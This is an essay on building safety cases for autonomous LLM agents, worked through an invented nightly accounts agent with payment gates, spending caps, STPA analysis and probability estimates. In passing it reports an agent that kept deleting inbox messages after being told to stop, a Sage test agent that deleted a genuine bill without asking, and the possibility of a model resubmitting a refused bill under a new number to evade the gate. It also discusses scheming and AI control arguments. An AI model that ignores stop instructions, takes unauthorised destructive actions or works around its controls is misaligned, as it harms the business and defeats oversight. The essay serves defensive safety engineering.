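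The scaffold can also end a run when the model keeps retrying. A rule that stopped the run after five identical failures would have halted the accounting agent in just over a second.

### Limits that do not need the model's cooperation

The main doubt about all these measures is that a capable model may try to get around them, so a limit should not depend on the model's cooperation. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. The instruction was text in a prompt, which the model could ignore, whereas a bank can decline payments above $500 whatever the model does.

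The wording of rule 15c3-5 suggests a good standard for agents. A company should keep caps, permissions and the off switch under its own direct and exclusive control, on systems the agent has no permission to change. It should also count refused actions and automatically end the run after too many. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a security alert and let the run continue, but an automatic cut-off would not have relied on their judgement.

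## What a safety case for a looped model must show

Limits on payments, permissions and running time protect a company only if they cover the ways its agent can do harm. In a safety case, the company explains why it believes they do, using claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "this payment system never pays a bill twice". The evidence might be a log of 3,000 failed attempts to make it pay a bill twice. The argument is the reason the log supports the claim, perhaps that the tests included days when the bank was slow to confirm payments.

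Safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case template for supporting a claim about cyberattack risk with evidence alone. Without an argument, a reader cannot judge whether tests of a model are also evidence about an agent built from it.

### From nuclear plants to AI

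Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI. The paper addresses catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but its six steps also suit smaller harms. The developer describes the whole system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies any assumptions about the setting, such as who has access. The developer divides the system into parts, then assesses what each could do alone and what they could do together. The case covers a fixed period, and extending that period requires a new assessment.

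Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the safeguards around the system would prevent it from causing the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the system reliably behaves well even though it could cause the harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues also warn that testers will probably not find the best scaffold for every dangerous task, so a model that seems incapable in tests may be more capable in somebody else's agent.

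Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will manage severe risks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been sketching cases for models more advanced than today's. Its researchers have written templates for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks and that safeguards can contain an untrustworthy model. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, presents such work as a way to carry out the frameworks' plans.

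In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case arguing that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue its own aims while hiding them from its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) judged it by the standards for deploying a system, which are stricter than those for research. The reviewers found that the case did not make clear which decision it supported and left gaps in its hazard assessment. The case also used the model's behaviour on specific tasks to support a claim that the model lacked dangerous capabilities altogether.

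Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, considered a fictional robot maker that wants a coding agent to write its product software. They concluded that companies that buy access to a model would benefit from a safety case for it, which they could include in their own, but that developers do not currently supply one.

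### "It only responds to prompts" as a safety case

For a chat assistant that answers accounting questions, the argument might look like this:

Claim: the assistant is very unlikely to cause serious harm by accident.

1. Nothing happens unless a person asks. (Evidence: the software has no timer or other automatic trigger.)
2. A person reads each output before it has any effect. (Evidence: the software can only display text.)
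3. Each exchange starts afresh. (Evidence: the software deletes each conversation when it ends.)
4. Tests on single answers cover the use. (Evidence: accountants have graded a large sample of answers to typical questions.)

If all four premises are true, a wrong answer does harm only when somebody believes and acts on it, and it cannot affect later answers. The graded sample shows roughly how often wrong answers occur. This is a reasonable safety case for a chat assistant, although staff may still trust a wrong answer.

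The premises about asking, reading and starting afresh describe the people and software around the model, which makes them control arguments in Clymer and colleagues' terms. A developer can therefore make all three false by adding a scaffold, without changing the model. The tests then no longer cover how the model is used, because they relied on those premises being true.

#### Nothing happens unless a person asks

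An autonomous loop needs a person to supply at most the first prompt. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that starts whenever somebody edits the calendar. *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes agents "working perpetually behind the scenes" on monthly reports, with people assigned to oversee them.

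A developer can require a person to start each run and have the scaffold end it after an hour. This takes little effort, though no work gets done when that person is away. It restores only part of the protection, because one click may set off hundreds of actions.

#### A person reads each output before it has any effect

An autonomous loop removes this check by definition. The developer can restore it by requiring approval for every action, but people approve slowly and let many bad actions through. They also may not see everything they are approving. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

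Doshi and colleagues suggest asking the user only about doubtful or high-stakes actions. Software outside the agent would block some of the other actions, require some and allow the rest. This would make the agent less flexible, and someone would have to write the rules.

Reviewing an agent's warnings can also take a lot of work. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, had agents look for errors in the accounts of simulated Brazilian companies. Adding an agent to a strong set of fixed rules found nine more errors but raised 123 more false alarms, so a reviewer would have investigated about 14 false alarms for each additional error.

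#### Each exchange starts afresh

A loop carries notes and files from one call to the next, and those notes can be wrong. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the notes that agents kept while working on accounting problems. The most common fault was leaving out transactions, but the agents also duplicated some and invented others, including a payment for a sandwich that nobody had mentioned.

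If the developer deletes the agent's notes after every run, including a note that a supplier often sends two identical bills, the agent will query those bills again every month. The agent's earlier changes to the accounts will also remain, and the next run will treat them as facts. The developer cannot remove this feedback from earlier runs without making the agent useless, but can require the agent to check the accounts against records it cannot change, such as bank statements.

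#### Tests on single answers cover the use

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that engineers can test parts separately and combine the results only if the parts behave the same alone as they do together and there are no feedback loops between them. An agent has feedback loops by design, and the experiments with scaffolds show that models often behave differently inside a scaffold.

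More tests of the bare model would not restore this premise. The developer has to test the complete agent over many consecutive runs, which takes longer and must be repeated after changes. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 160 accounting tasks, eight times each. The most successful model got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% right all eight times. Newer models may do better, but one correct run is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

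#### Doing without the loop

A developer can also restore most of the original argument by removing the loop. In a later experiment, Theodoro and Theodoro used a model only to transcribe each scanned page, and ordinary software then checked the figures. They measured the cost of each method's mistakes in expected fines and wasted hours. Mistakes cost less with this method than with rules combined with an agent in 54 of 60 simulated companies, and never cost more. They call the result exploratory because a check on their scoring system failed. Still, a company should compare its agent with a simpler design before writing a safety case for the agent.

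### A replacement case for an accounts agent

Suppose a company decides it does need an agent. At 2 a.m. every night, the agent compares the bank statement with the ledger, the company's record of what it has paid and owes. It corrects the ledger where the two differ and requests payment of any bills that are due. The safety case covers one version of the model, with one scaffold and one set of tools and permissions, working on this company's supplier accounts for three months. The company and its figures are invented.

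System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's four-step method for finding hazards, suits this task because it looks for accidents in which every part works as specified.

#### Step 1: losses and hazards

The company first lists what it wants to avoid: losing money, leaving suppliers unpaid and publishing false accounts. It then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the company has paid a bill twice. Whether this becomes a loss depends partly on whether the supplier returns the money, which the company can't control.

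Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the company pays each bill at most once. A further constraint is that if the company does pay a bill twice, somebody must find out the next morning and ask for the money back.

#### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the company draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. The finance manager sets the agent's limits. The agent changes the ledger and sends payment requests to a payment gate, a separate program that accepts or refuses them. The agent reads the ledger, the bank statement and its own notes.

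The diagram reveals a weakness, because the agent itself writes to two of its three sources of information. Only the bank statement is independent.

The diagram should also include the supporting software and staff. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis, along with the software that checks the tool's reports and the engineer on call. It found hazards such as an unlogged model call and a report sent out before anyone had resolved its errors.

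#### Step 3: unsafe actions

The company then considers how each action could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways, which for payments would be:

- The agent does not request a payment that is due.
- It requests a payment that the company has already made.
- It requests a payment at the wrong time, such as before the goods arrive.
- It stops a batch of payments too soon or continues it for too long.

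#### Step 4: causes, limits and evidence

Finally, the company works out why each unsafe action might happen. For a looped agent, this should include how the agent's earlier actions could contribute. The table adds the limit that would catch each action and the evidence that the limit works.

| Unsafe action | How feedback could cause it | Limit that catches it | Evidence needed (invented figures) |
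|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a bill twice | The bank confirms slowly, so the ledger still shows the bill as unpaid the next night | The payment gate accepts each bill once and remembers refusals between runs | 3,000 attempted duplicates, some with delayed confirmations, and none paid |
| Deletes a genuine bill as a duplicate | A note about one duplicate makes the agent suspect every similar bill | The agent can flag bills but has no permission to delete them | 100 attempted deletions, all refused |
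| Invents an entry to make the totals agree | The next run treats the entry as a fact and adjusts others to match | Separate software rejects entries without a matching bank record or supplier document | 200 planted false entries, all found within one night |
| Retries a failed correction all night | Each error message becomes part of the next prompt | The scaffold stops after five identical failures, and the model provider enforces a $50 nightly cap | Monthly tests that trip both cut-offs on purpose |
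| Leaves a due bill unpaid | The agent wrongly marked the bill as paid on an earlier night | Separate software compares due bills with the bank statement and sends the manager a list | 50 bills wrongly marked as paid, all on the manager's list |

Some of these mistakes have happened. In Accounting Today's *Rogue agents*, Aaron Harris, chief technology officer of the accounting software company Sage, describes an experimental agent that kept a fictional company's books. The agent received two bills from one supplier for the same amount on the same day, took them for duplicates and deleted one without asking. Another agent mistook course purchases for duplicate payments and recommended refunding thousands of dollars. It had read-only access, so its owner could ignore the advice.

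The separate checks should run automatically. In an early experiment by Theodoro and Theodoro, agents could run a rule-based checker whenever they chose, but in about 40% of runs they used up all their tool calls without reporting anything. Some of the agents had read a file containing clues to the errors, so the experiment does not measure their skill fairly.

The company will probably have to run the planted-error tests itself. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that introduced errors into a trading agent's records and compared those records with a broker's. It describes an experiment in which small changes to an agent's record of its holdings led to large losses without tripping any risk controls. For accounting, *FinBalance* (2026) provides a program that generates sets of documents with known inconsistencies, so testers can check the agent's work against exact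 answers.

#### One branch in numbers

Suppose the company wants the chance of paying any bill twice to stay below 1% over the three months. In rehearsals on copies of old accounts, the agent wrongly requests a second payment an average of six times every three months. Tests suggest that the payment gate misses at most one such request in 1,000. The chance that at least one gets through is then at most 1 − 0.999⁶, or about 0.6%, which meets the target.

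This calculation assumes that the agent makes each mistaken request once. If it instead repeated each one every night until the three months ended, about 45 times on average, six requests would become 270. If the gate kept no record of its refusals, the chance of paying a bill twice would then be about 24%, so the safety case needs evidence that this record survives restarts and software updates.

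### Objections to safety cases

#### People write them to persuade

A company that wants to use an agent has a reason to look for evidence that the agent is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave's official report on the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case had missed the main dangers. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the report also blamed safety cases for a "culture of paper safety". Leveson has also criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

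Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern but reject the criticism that people write safety cases only at the end of development. That criticism is fairer in AI, because Feakins and colleagues found that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished system. Developers of an accounts agent should start the safety case before they choose the agent's permissions, while they can still change the design to address a hazard.

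STPA reduces the bias because analysts start from losses and ask how they could happen. Outside reviewers can also try to show that the system is unsafe, as Leveson advises and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did. Barrett and colleagues also propose testing whether the decision-maker understands the case. For example, a finance manager might have to predict what the agent would do if the bank statement arrived a day late. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone. None of these measures helps much if the company withholds its worst test results.

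#### Short tests miss rare failures

Ninety nights without an accident would show, with 95% confidence, only that accidents happen on fewer than about one night in 30. Calculated failure rates can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a dangerous failure once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries failed within two weeks in 2013.

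The company can reply that its case depends mainly on the limits, which it can test thousands of times by triggering them on purpose. It does not have to wait for the agent to make a rare mistake if it can show that the payment gate would block the resulting request. Testers should also give the agent as much computing power as it will have in use, since AISI found that increasing computing power changes what agents can do.

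This reply works only for failures that somebody thought to test. Clymer and colleagues call inputs "black swans" when they are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A cap on total payments would limit the money lost to black swans, but not the other harms they cause. The 0.6% estimate is also less exact than it looks. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that methods for calculating confidence in such arguments give trustworthy results. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs, such as gates with and without a record of past refusals.

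#### Any change voids the case

Even a change to an agent's instructions can invalidate earlier test results. Jason Bradley, of the audit software company Caseware, told Accounting Today that when an agent was given accounting instructions, its scores improved in five of eight categories, but its score on defining basic concepts fell from 86% to 76%. A new model or tool could have larger effects.

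This objection is correct for the parts of the case that depend on what changed. The company should therefore record which evidence depends on the model. If it replaces the model, its tests of how the payment gate handles ordinary duplicates remain valid, because the gate is separate software. But it must measure again how often the agent makes mistaken requests. It must also look for new ways around the gate, since a more persistent model might resubmit a refused bill under a new number.

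Feakins and colleagues argue that people should keep using a safety case, and updating it as they learn more, until the system is retired. The gate's log of refusals would help them update it. If the gate misses one mistaken request in 1,000, the chance of a double payment is just under 1% after ten mistaken requests and above 1% after eleven. The company could have the gate suspend the agent after the tenth, even if no money has been wrongly paid out.
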